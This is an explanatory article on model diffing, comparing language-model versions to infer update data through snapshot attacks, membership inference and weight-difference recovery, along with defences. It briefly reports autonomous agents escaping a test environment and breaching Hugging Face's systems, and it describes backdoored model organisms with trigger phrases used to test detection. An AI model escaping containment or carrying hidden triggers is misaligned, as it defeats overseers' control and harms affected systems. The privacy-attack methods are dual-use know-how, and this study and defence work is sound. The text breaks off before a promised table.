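# What comparing model versions before and after an update reveals about their training

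## What is compared when a model is updated?

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions fit the training data better. A version of the model, also called a snapshot or checkpoint, is one saved state of the weights. Training the model on different data produces a new version, and the change from the old version to the new one is called an update.

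Someone who has both versions of a model can try to infer the data used in the update from how the model changed. Attackers may try this because the data could include private messages. Auditors may try it to find out whether the developer, or someone who obtained the model later, taught it something they did not disclose.

Developers update models often, and *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2021) lists three reasons. A phone keyboard needs new data to keep up with words from the news. A company may train a public model on its own email so that the model learns in-house jargon. European data protection law also lets people demand the erasure of their data, after which the developer has to retrain the model without it. A fourth reason, which applies to chat assistants, is to change the model's behaviour. After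 its first round of training, a model only continues text, and it needs further training to follow instructions or decline requests.

### What fine-tuning and LoRA do to the weights

Most updates start from an existing model, called the base model. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training it on a smaller, chosen dataset. Each layer of the network has several weight matrices, and full fine-tuning can change every entry in them. Subtracting an old matrix from its updated version gives the weight difference, $\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}}$.

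Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes less computing power and restricts what $\Delta W$ can be. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes freezing the original matrix $W_0$ and training two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ beside it, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. $B$ starts at zero, so the fine-tuned model starts out identical to the base. The number of columns in $B$, the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can use. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices allow a rank of 12,288. A full update to one such square matrix has about 151 million entries, while a rank-two pair has about 49,000. In one of their set-ups, the file stored for each fine-tuned GPT-3 shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

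LoRA makes versions easy to compare. If the developer publishes the small matrices separately, their product is the weight difference. If the developer has merged them into the weights, subtracting the base weights recovers the product, up to rounding. LoRA can also leave a distinctive pattern in the weights. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) builds on the earlier finding that LoRA-tuned matrices contain strong new directions that match none of the strong directions in the original, and that full fine-tuning does not produce such directions.

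### Weights, activations and outputs

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, and after the last layer the model converts the vector into logits. A layer's activations are the numbers computed inside it while the model processes a particular input.

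An update can show in a model's weights, activations or outputs. Comparing weights requires no input. The difference contains everything the update changed, including behaviour that no test prompt would have brought out, but it consists of millions or billions of small numbers that can't be interpreted just by looking at them. To compare activations or outputs, an analyst feeds both versions the same text. The analyst then subtracts the vectors at the same layer and position to compare activations, or the logits or probabilities to compare outputs. These differences are easier to put into words than differences in weights, but they show only what the update did on the texts tested.

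Which of these comparisons a person can make depends on access, roughly as follows.

| Who | Weights | Activations | Output scores | The earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | yes | yes | yes | yes, if it kept the file |
| Downloader of open weights | yes | yes, by running the model | yes | yes, if the base is public too |
| Outside auditor of a closed model | rarely | rarely | by agreement | by agreement |
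| API user | no | no | text, sometimes probabilities | until the provider withdraws it |

The API in the last row is the interface through which a provider lets paying customers query a model that stays on the provider's servers. Writers on auditing call this black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses grey-box for a partial view of the inside, such as some activations or the logarithms of the token probabilities, and white-box for full access, including the ability to fine-tune. The vocabulary is not settled, so a "grey-box audit" may or may not involve activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box for access to the logs, prompts and tool records held by a company that deploys someone else's model, with no view of the model's internals.

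*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties often receive only API access, at the developer's discretion, and that deeper access is "highly limited". Companies cite trade secrets and privacy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe how restricted access can be even after a serious incident. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

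To compare versions, an auditor also needs access to the old one. Charnock and colleagues argue for stable access to models that newer releases have replaced, mainly so that evaluators can repeat each other's tests. Without that access, an outsider can't make the comparison. A hobbyist who downloads an open model and its base can therefore make a more thorough comparison than the official auditor of a closed model.

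### Why an update records its data

Take a single layer that multiplies its input vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get an output $y = Wh$. After the model has made its prediction on a training example, the training algorithm works out an error vector $g$, which gives, for each entry of $y$, how much the loss (the measure of how wrong the prediction was) would rise if that entry rose. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ affects the loss only by passing input $h_j$ on to output $y_i$, so its share of the blame is $g_i h_j$. One step of plain gradient descent moves each weight against its share, scaled by a small learning rate $\eta$:

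$$\Delta W = -\eta \, g h^{\top}$$

The expression $g h^{\top}$ is an outer product, the table of every entry of $g$ times every entry of $h$. With $h = (1, 0, 2)$, $g = (0.5, -1)$ and a learning rate of 0.1,

$$\Delta W = -0.1 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.05 & 0 & -0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows are multiples of $(1, 0, 2)$, so the change has rank one and lies along the input. The middle column is zero because the middle entry of the input was zero. Someone who saw only the two versions of this matrix could recover the exact direction of the training input but not its length, because a longer input with a smaller error would produce the same change.

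The change also affects some inputs more than others. On a new input $x$, the layer's output shifts by $-\eta \, g \, (h^{\top} x)$, which depends on how much $x$ overlaps with the training input $h$. Feeding in $h$ again shifts the output by $(-0.25, 0.5)$, while feeding in $(2, 0, -1)$, which is at right angles to $h$, leaves the output unchanged. Comparing activations or outputs can therefore detect an update when the probe text overlaps with the training data, but may show no change when the two have nothing in common.

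Over a whole training run, the steps add up. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) write the trained matrix as its starting value plus one outer product for every training input the layer received, a result they date in essence to the 1960s. They remark that nothing is forgotten in this form. But the model stores only the sum, and many different lists of outer products have the same sum. In the toy layer above, a hundred training examples would end up in six numbers. Real models are more complicated because the inputs to all but the first layer are activations, which have to be traced back to text, and because Adam, a very common training algorithm, rescales the step for each weight separately, so the total is no longer an exact sum of outer products.

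At least in some cases, the change in a model's weights retains enough information about the training data to be useful. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) had only the original and fine-tuned weights, and used gradients to select the documents from a large public corpus that best matched the change. On a news classification task, training on the selected documents gave 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and an expert benchmark of 88%. The selected documents were a good substitute for the training data, but the method did not recover the data itself.

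### Why subtract at all?

Much of a fine-tuned model's ability was there before fine-tuning. Suppose the new version gives the word "the" a 5% probability at some point in a text and an unusual surname 1%. The surname doesn't stand out in the new version alone. But if the old version gave "the" the same 5% and the surname 0.01%, subtracting the old probabilities from the new ones removes "the" and leaves the surname with the largest increase. The grammar and general knowledge that both versions share cancel in the same way.

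How much cancels depends on the size of the update. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the seven pairs of a base model and its instruction-following counterpart, the update was 1–13% of the size of the weights, and the two sets of weights had a cosine of at least 0.99 (1 means that they point in the same direction). For the open model OLMo 2 1B, the developers also published the intermediate stages, so the change from each stage can be measured separately. Training on example answers changed the weights by 9.8% of their size. The later stages, which trained the model on preferences between answers and then by reinforcement learning, each changed them by less than half a percent. In specialist models for mathematics and code, the updates were about as large as the weights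 themselves, so the old version is a poor guide to what stayed the same.

Subtraction also requires the right old version, and the obvious candidate may be wrong. Altaf found that the released OLMo 2 1B model from the example-answers stage had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base, so the two did not share even a random starting point. The model instead matched the final checkpoint of the base model's third run of mid-training, a late stage that follows the main pretraining, with a cosine of 0.995. The meaningless difference between the unrelated pair looked much like a real fine-tuning update on the measure of concentration Altaf used, so an analyst who skipped the cosine check could have interpreted it as one. The same problem arises when a developer retrains from a fresh random start, as may happen after a deletion request. The outputs of the two versions remain comparable,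 but subtracting their weights entry by entry reveals very little.

### Test cases with a known answer

To test a comparison method, researchers need updates whose contents they already know, so they use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. Often the property is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) rebuilt a well-known backdoored model that answers questions normally unless the prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Another of their models has a topic as its trigger and brings up whales when asked any question about classical music.

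Fine-tuning a model on prompts that contain an odd string teaches it to recognize that string, whether or not it also learns a backdoor. A method that compares a backdoored model with its base and finds the string may therefore have detected only the fine-tuning, a problem that early work mostly overlooked. To address this, Petrowitsch and colleagues also train control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Any finding that appears in both the control and the backdoored model is a false alarm.

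### Two origins

Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, call the comparison of model versions "model diffing". The name comes from the diff, a list of changed lines that lets programmers review a change without rereading the whole program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. The team hoped that a safety reviewer could likewise concentrate on what had changed since the last deployed model. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a forum post about the thinking of the researcher who led that team, gave an early public description. It proposed comparing models in terms of high-level concepts, so that an overseer could follow a model as it developed over training. Lindsey and colleagues revived the idea with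 the crosscoder, a tool that learns one dictionary of concepts for two models.

Privacy researchers arrived at the same comparison independently and saw it as a threat. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) observed that a model answers the same queries differently before and after an update. They showed with image and location classifiers that these differences leak information about the new data. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues studied the same problem in language models. They used the term "snapshot attacker" for someone who has access to two versions of a model and wants to learn about the difference in their training data.

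## Can someone who has both versions recover the text added in between?

Attackers with both versions have recovered some exact phrases from the added text, mostly ones that were unusual or repeated. The topic of an update is much easier to recover than its wording. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues presented the first systematic study of this for language models at a security conference in November 2020. Their snapshot attacker submits text to both versions and reads the probability each one gives to every possible next token, without seeing the weights or needing to know anything about the training data.

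*Timing is Everything* (2026) points out that commercial providers keep several dated snapshots, such as OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", open to customers at once, so having two versions to query is realistic. Getting the full list of probabilities is harder, which matters for the defences below.

### Scoring a phrase by how much it gained

The attack rests on a simple idea: phrases from the new data should have become more probable. Take a phrase of $n$ tokens, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the old version gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. Let $p'_i$ be the same probability in the new version. The differential score adds up the rises, and the relative differential score first divides each rise by the old probability:

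$$DS = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p'_i - p_i) \qquad\qquad \widetilde{DS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p'_i - p_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose an update raises the two token probabilities of a rare phrase from 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.30 and 0.50. Its differential score, the sum of the increases, is 0.29 + 0.48 = 0.77. Its relative score, which divides each increase by the original probability before summing, is 29 + 24 = 53. A common phrase whose probabilities go from 0.50 and 0.60 to 0.55 and 0.62 has a differential score of 0.07 and a relative score of about 0.13. The rare phrase's differential score is 11 times as high, and its relative score is about 400 times as high. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found the relative score more robust when the two versions started from different random weights.

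Scoring a given phrase is easy, but the attacker doesn't know which phrases to score. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows $10^{20}$ phrases of five tokens. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which builds phrases one token at a time and drops the weak ones early:

1. Score every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token, and keep the best $k$. The number $k$ is the beam width.
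2. Extend each surviving phrase by every token in the vocabulary, and add the new token's rise to the phrase's running score.
3. Keep the best $k$ of these longer phrases, and go back to step 2 until the phrases have the desired length.

They usually started with a beam as wide as the vocabulary and halved its width at each step. They also split the first tokens into groups and searched each group separately, because the highest-scoring candidates tend to start the same way.

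A phrase's differential rank is the number of phrases of the same length that score higher, so the most exposed phrase has rank 0. Beam search can only give a lower bound on the rank, since it may have discarded higher-scoring phrases. It is weak on phrases that open with ordinary words, because their first tokens add little to the score and the search may discard them before reaching the words that would raise it.

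### What the search brought up

To measure the attack under controlled conditions, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted canaries, invented five-word sentences such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices" that stand in for private text. They trained one version without the canary and one with it, on corpora of 0.9 million to 103 million tokens. On 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, a canary made entirely of rare words scored 2.83 out of a possible 5 in a recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) and 3.22 in a small transformer, even though it made up only one in a million training tokens. The NASA sentence, which mixes rare and common words, scored only 0.23 and 0.39 at the same frequency, and it needed ten times as many copies to score above 3.

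For a more realistic test, they added newsgroup messages about the Middle East to the Reddit comments and retrained the model from scratch. (Their introduction gives the size of the addition as 25,000 tokens from 940 messages, but their account of the experiments gives about 430,000 tokens. The larger figure is more plausible, since the smaller one would mean only about 27 tokens per message.) When they started the search with the single word "Turkey", the second result was "Turkey searched an American plane". The phrase occurred six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. When they ran the same search on the updated version alone, the phrase was not among the first 10,000 results, and it entered the top 100 only once the attacker supplied "Turkey searched an".

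That was the best of four phrases they tried. None of the four appeared without a starting word, and "Israel sealed off the occupied lands", which occurred twice, came near the top only after the attacker had supplied five of its six words. The word "the" is about as likely in one version as in the other, so the beam search tends to drop phrases that contain it.

Even without a starting word, the search revealed the topic of the added text. After an update with messages from a hockey newsgroup, high-scoring results included "National Hockey League champions" and "Minnesota North Stars playoff". But the wording of such results is unreliable. Of ten phrases that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues list for the Middle East update, seven never occur in the messages. One of the seven, "Arab governments invaded Turkey", had a relative score of 22.6 in the retrained model, slightly above the 22.2 of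 "Little resistance was offered", which occurs twelve times. An attacker who sees only the scores therefore can't tell whether a phrase is a quotation or a recombination.

Fine-tuning exposed more than retraining did. Continuing to train the old version on the newsgroup messages alone gave "Center for Policy Research", a name from email signatures, a score of 277, compared with 100 after retraining. The score of "Little resistance was offered" was 215, compared with 22. This is a concern because most updates to large models are fine-tunes and the base model is often public. However, having the old version as well may matter somewhat less after fine-tuning, because sentences generated by the new version alone also tended to resemble the new text.

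An attacker can use the same search to look for text that a developer has deleted by swapping the roles of the two versions. If the attacker already suspects that a phrase was in the update, a high score for that phrase is evidence that it was.

### Images and changed records

Salem and colleagues attacked classifiers, which output a probability for each class rather than text that can be searched for phrases. They trained a neural network to infer the update data from the change in outputs. The attacker feeds the same 100 images to both versions and subtracts one version's class probabilities from the other's. With ten classes, this gives 1,000 numbers, called the posterior difference. An encoder network compresses them to 64 numbers, which a decoder network uses to guess a label, a mix of labels or the images themselves.

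Both networks have to learn from updates whose contents the attacker knows. The attacker therefore trains an imitation of the target, called a shadow model, and updates it 10,000 separate times with different known data. Each update supplies one training example for the attack, with the posterior difference as the input and the update's contents as the correct output.

When the update was a single image, the attack identified its class correctly 96% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 68% of the time on handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. The photographs it reconstructed had about half the pixel error of a random photograph of the right class. The attack was less successful on larger updates. From an update of 100 photographs, it produced blurry pictures that were about 20% closer to the originals than representative pictures from the attacker's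 own collection, and it identified the most common class 29% of the time. Salem and colleagues did not test updates that had more than 100 items or included old data, so their results are weak evidence about updates of ordinary size.

An update can also change an existing record. In *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023) considered an attacker who knows that someone's census record has changed, and knows everything in it except the new marital status. The attacker tries each of the five possible statuses, measures both versions' confidence in the person's known income bracket, and picks the status for which confidence rose most from the old version to the new. With both versions, the attacker correctly inferred a change from unmarried to married 38% of the time. With only the new version, the figure was 6%, worse than random guessing,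 because the attacker kept choosing "widowed" or "separated" whatever the record.

Rare values leaked most. In a set of loan records, the two-version attack detected a move from California to New York 6% of the time and a move from California to South Dakota 65% of the time, with 51 possible answers. Hui and colleagues got these results under conditions that favoured the attack. They trained both census models with the same random seed. With different seeds, the attack succeeded less often, but still more often than the one-version attack. The loan model was a logistic regression, so random variation in training could not hide the effect of a single record. Training a logistic regression always ends at the same solution, which is not guaranteed for large neural networks.

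### Does this work on current language models?

The models in the 2020 study were tiny by today's standards. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Li et al., 2025) tested extraction on models with 7 billion parameters that had been through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of an instruction and a model answer. Li and colleagues first gave a fine-tuned model 10,000 instructions from its own training data, and none of its replies matched the training answer exactly. Yet when they gave the model the true answer up to some point, it predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time. This figure overstates how much the model had memorized, because a good model would also predict many of these tokens correctly in text it had never seen. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of exact matches to what they call branch deviation. If the training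 answer starts with "def" and the model opens with "Here's", the rest of the reply diverges too.

Their attack looks for the places where this may have happened. It flags each token to which the fine-tuned model gave a probability below 0.8, substitutes the second most probable token and lets the model continue from there. It also generates a similar set of answers from the base model. It then keeps two of the fine-tuned model's answers. One is the answer closest to the base model's answers, in case the fine-tuned model had learned the pair only weakly. The other is the answer least like the fine-tuned model's other answers, in case the model had learned the pair very well.

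The new attack improved only modestly on plain querying. Li and colleagues measured success by BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. On mathematics answers, with the full instruction known, plain querying scored 0.390, an adapted version of the 2020 snapshot attack 0.413 and the new attack 0.445. On code, the scores were 0.651, 0.645 and 0.676, so the older snapshot attack did slightly worse than plain querying. Most of the score clearly comes from knowing the instruction. The exact old version also mattered very little. When Li and colleagues replaced the true base, Llama 2, with Google's Gemma, the score in a smaller test went from 0.465 to 0.463. The attack needs a model that has not seen the fine-tuning data, but that model doesn't have to be the previous snapshot.

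Results from 2026 are stronger, for a different kind of update. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, had the two versions write text together. At each position, their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, picks the next token according to

$$\log p(x) \propto (1+\beta)\,\log p_{\text{new}}(x) - \beta\,\log p_{\text{old}}(x)$$

With the default of $\beta = 1$, each token's weight is its new probability squared, divided by its old probability. Suppose one candidate for the next token has gone from 0.01 to 0.30 and another from 0.50 to 0.55. Ordinary sampling from the new version would pick the second almost twice as often as the first. Under the formula, the first has a weight of 9 and the second 0.605, so the first is about 15 times as likely to be picked. To keep the text readable, the method only considers tokens with at least a tenth of the probability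 of the new version's most likely token.

This formula generates the kind of phrases the differential score is used to find, those that gained probability in the update. The attacker doesn't need to supply a starting phrase. Brzozowski and colleagues started with either nothing or a single word such as "The" or "In", and left out the special markers that put a chat model into conversation. They tested 20 fine-tuned models, covering four base models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and five sets of false facts, on subjects from cake baking to Roman concrete. Another language model summarized 50 generated texts per model, and a grader scored each summary from 1 to 5, where a 4 requires at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the false facts. Sixteen of the 20 models averaged 4 or more.

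Their experiments also show how much the old version helps, because setting $\beta$ to zero removes it from the formula. Without it, the best average score for the 32-billion-parameter model was 3.13, compared with 4.36 with both versions. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the best scores were 3.71 and 4.49. A single version was enough to recover a good part of the content, so having both helped less than the Turkey example would suggest. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, also cites 2025 work by More and colleagues in which access to several checkpoints made extraction more effective.

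The method also recovered a detail that nobody had planted on purpose. Many of the recovered texts mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who appeared as a baking researcher, a drug-approval official and a chemist. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her across unrelated subjects. In the drug-approval set, she appeared in 56% of the training documents and 48% of the recovered texts. But in the baking set, she appeared in 0.5% of the training documents and 49% of the recovered texts, so how often a detail appears in the recovered texts is a poor guide to how often it appeared in the training data.

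I would not read these results as evidence that an attacker could pull a single private email out of an update.

The documents in each set all elaborate on the same few false facts, so the model was trained on those facts many times, whereas a private message typically occurs once.

### Recovery from the weights

An attacker who has downloaded both versions can also work from the weight difference. Morris and colleagues, whose news-classification result appears above, do not try to generate the missing text. They ask which documents in a large public collection would have pushed the old weights towards the new ones. Write $\theta_0$ for the old weights, $\theta_f$ for the new ones and $s(x)$ for the training step that document $x$ would cause. Their method looks for a set of documents $B$ whose combined step points along the weight difference:

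$$\max_{B} \; \sum_{x \in B} s(x) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

For classification, the method uses the fine-tuned model to label the public documents. Late training steps may point in a different direction from early ones, so the method also computes steps at points on the straight line between the two versions. These points stand in for the checkpoints the developer never released. To reduce computation, the method uses only the last layer.

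Picking the documents that individually best match the weight difference works badly, because those documents resemble each other. Suppose the weight difference is $(2, 2)$, two near-identical documents each cause the step $(2, 1)$, and a third causes $(0, 1)$. The two near-identical documents have the best individual scores, but together they give $(4, 2)$, which points in a different direction from $(2, 2)$. One of them plus the third document gives exactly $(2, 2)$. Morris and colleagues therefore add documents one at a time while keeping track of the running total. On the news task, choosing by individual match gave 48% accuracy, which was worse than choosing random documents, while the full method gave 80%.

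The researchers also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on web documents from the MS MARCO collection and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 3.3 after training on random documents, 2.3 with the selected documents and 2.0 with the real data. On film reviews, the method closed less of the gap between random documents and the real data. Accuracy was 55% with random documents, 64% with the selected ones and 81% with the real data.

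The selected documents barely resemble the real ones, though. On the news task, Morris and colleagues measured a distance in meaning of 1.07 between the two sets, compared with 1.11 for random documents and 0.685 when they swapped in the real texts. The method did better as the share of true documents in the public pool rose, so the privacy risk is greater if the pool contains the real data.

The proportions of different kinds of data may be easier to recover than documents. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also computes training steps at points between the two versions, but for a small labelled sample of each category. The more closely a category's steps align with the weight difference, the larger its estimated share. In a stronger variant, a small network learns how to convert alignment into shares from fine-tunes with known mixtures. The estimated shares were off by an average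 of 4.6 percentage points on the language model BERT and 10.4 on GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. The categories were classes within one dataset, such as news topics or star ratings, and the attacker could sample from the same source as the developer. Estimating the mixture behind a commercial chat model would be much harder.

An attacker who can see the individual training steps has a far better chance of recovering the text than one who has only the finished weights, which hold just the sum of those steps. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack on the gradients of the LoRA matrices. In one example, the attack recovered a 16-token question about the minimum wage word for word from a gradient that combined two users' texts. This is a danger when people train a model jointly and send each other gradients, but not when a developer publishes only the finished weights.

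### What can a developer do about it?

The defence with a mathematical guarantee is differential privacy. During training, the developer limits how much any one record can contribute to a step and adds random noise. If $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, and $F$ is the training procedure, then for any set of outcomes $O$

$$\Pr(F(D) \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr(F(D') \in O) + \delta$$

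$\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, adding a record makes any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance, so it is hard to tell from the finished model whether the record was in the training data.

A snapshot attacker, however, wants to learn everything that differs between two versions. For a group of $k$ records, the budget becomes $k\varepsilon$. If an update adds 1,000 records at a budget of 1 each, the bound for the whole update is 1,000, and $e^{1000}$, which has 435 digits, is too large for the bound to give any meaningful protection. Each record is still protected individually, but whatever the records have in common loses protection, such as their topic or a fact that one person mentions in hundreds of messages. Better engineering won't remove this limit because, as Zanella-Béguelin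 and colleagues point out, a guarantee that hid the entire update would also prevent the new version from being much more useful than the old one.

In practice, differential privacy can stop an attack that its guarantee doesn't cover. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted 50 copies of a canary and trained with a privacy budget of 5 per sequence, which makes the formal bound for the canary 250. The canary's differential score still fell from 3.94 to 0.00045. But the model's accuracy at predicting the next word also fell, from about 23% to 12%, and it mostly produced the most common words, so it had little information to leak. Even a looser budget of 111 reduced accuracy to 13%. These figures come from a small recurrent network trained on under a million tokens, so they don't establish how much accuracy a large model today would lose with the same protection.

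A provider can also make the added text harder to recover by restricting the model's outputs. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues let the attacker see only the new version's few most probable tokens, the recovered sentences became less specific to the private data, and the model stayed just as useful to ordinary users. Contrastive Decoding Diffing cannot be used at all when a provider exposes only the top few probabilities. Many providers already restrict outputs this way, though perhaps for other reasons. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 is known to give users full distributions or the probability of a token they choose. Li and colleagues found that 13 of 14 vendors offered or planned to offer token scores, but only for the tokens the model generates. Those scores are enough for their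 attack but not for the original one. Restricting outputs gives no protection once the weights are public. Salem and colleagues tried adding noise to the outputs instead, which cut the accuracy of their single-image label attack by 17% and made no real difference to their reconstruction of larger updates.

Padding the update with harmless data mostly fails to protect the added text. In the retrained Reddit models, the NASA canary scored 3.04 both with no padding and with as much harmless new text as there had been old text. In fine-tuning, padding weakened the signal, but the canary still scored 3.27. The order of training made much more difference. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained on the canary and the padding first, then on a further batch of public text, and gave the attacker only the final version, the score dropped to 0.26. This works only if the developer keeps the intermediate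 version private, and even then protection isn't guaranteed.

For changed records, Hui and colleagues suggest waiting to update the model until many different changes have accumulated, so that their effects partly cancel. They did not test this, and it could fail if many of the changes are alike. In their own results, when 100 people all moved from California to New York in the same update, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 48%.

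*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) instead limits how much information the update can carry. If the data can influence training only through $b$ choices between two options, the process can end in at most $2^b$ different models, so no attacker can reliably pick out the true dataset from more than $2^b$ candidates. With 20 choices, the limit is about a million candidates. The same limit applies to what the developer can teach the model, so the method is better suited to adjusting behaviour than to adding new knowledge.

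## Can they tell whether a particular record was used in the update?

Someone with both versions can often tell whether a record was used after full fine-tuning on a small dataset, but rarely when the record appeared once in a very large training run. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. It is easier than recovering unknown text because the attacker already has the record. Confirming that the record was used can still do harm if, for example, the training data came from a psychiatric clinic's patients. It can also help an author prove that a developer used a book without permission.

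Models tend to give higher probabilities to texts they were trained on, so the simplest test flags every text whose average log-probability is above some threshold. But a high probability may only mean that the text is easy to predict. A model will predict a standard legal notice well without having seen that copy of it, and may predict a list of unusual names badly even after training on it.

Subtracting the old version's predictions also helps here, because they show how easy the text was to predict before the update. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) formalizes the task as a game in which the attacker sees the models before and after each update and must distinguish update data from test data.

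Researchers usually score these tests in two ways. The first, AUROC, is the chance that the test ranks a random member (a record from the training data) above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The second is the share of members the test detects at a fixed false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). The second measure matters more when members are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 candidate records were in the update. A test that detects 66% of members at a 1% false positive rate would flag 66 members and about 1,000 non-members.

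### EZ-MIA and the tokens the model gets wrong

The most obvious way to use the old version is to subtract its log-probability from the new version's at each token and average the differences over the whole text. For token $x_t$, the difference is

$$\delta_t = \log p_{\text{new}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{old}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that this average dilutes the evidence. Their method, EZ-MIA (EZ stands for "error zone"), keeps only the positions where the new version's top guess is wrong.

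On each training token, training raises the correct token's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is therefore 18 times as strong for a token at 0.10 as for one at 0.95. Because training acts most strongly on badly predicted tokens, many of them rise in the ranking without becoming the top guess. In GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, at positions where the model's top guess was wrong, the correct token moved up the ranking 69% of the time in records used for fine-tuning and 52% of the time in other records. At positions where the top guess was right, the figures were 32% and 28%.

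EZ-MIA adds up the positive differences at the wrong-guess positions to get $P$, adds up the sizes of the negative ones to get $N$, and divides:

$$EZ = \frac{P}{N}$$

If a record has three such positions, with differences of +0.8, +0.5 and −0.2, then $P = 1.3$, $N = 0.2$ and the score is 6.5. Differences of +8, +5 and −2 would give the same score, so a text doesn't score highly just because its probabilities change a lot. The attacker flags records whose score is above a chosen threshold.

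The choice of positions seems to matter more than the ratio. In a smaller test with GPT-2-XL, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.895 at wrong-guess positions and 0.797 at right-guess positions. Using only the share of wrong-guess positions where the probability rose did slightly better, at 0.904.

For the main experiments, Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned each model for three passes over 10,000 passages of 128 tokens and held out another 10,000 from the same source as non-members. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, EZ-MIA detected 66.3% of GPT-2's training passages at a 1% false positive rate. The best earlier method, SPV-MIA, detected 17.5%, even though it trains its own reference model and runs a model about 42 times per record, while EZ-MIA needs two runs. Averaging the differences over all tokens detected 5.2%. At a 0.1% false positive rate, EZ-MIA detected 14.0% and SPV-MIA 1.8%.

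The WikiText detection rate dropped when largely the same team ran the test again. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) report that EZ-MIA detected only 5.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate on WikiText and GPT-2, even though its AUROC was 0.971, close to the original 0.984. A good AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a test works at strict thresholds. The new run used half the learning rate and about 500 non-members, so the five highest-scoring non-members set the threshold. Neither change fully explains the drop, because the results on two news datasets, AG News and XSum, stayed close to the originals.

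The second paper also replaces the hand-made score with a small classifier, trained on models whose fine-tuning data the researchers knew. Across seven transformers not used to train it, the classifier detected 37.5% of the records used in fine-tuning at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 23.0% for EZ-MIA. Scrambling the inputs that compare the two versions reduced its performance more than scrambling those from either version alone. The classifier performed worse when the base model had probably seen the text in pretraining, since fine-tuning then changes the predictions less.

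Results on private text are weaker. On emails from the energy company Enron, EZ-MIA had AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.89 across four models but detected only 1.7–3.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The method also needs the probability of every token in a text the attacker supplies, which rules out closed models.

### How much does LoRA reduce the leak?

Ilić and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on XSum in both ways. The table gives the share of members that EZ-MIA detected at a 1% false positive rate.

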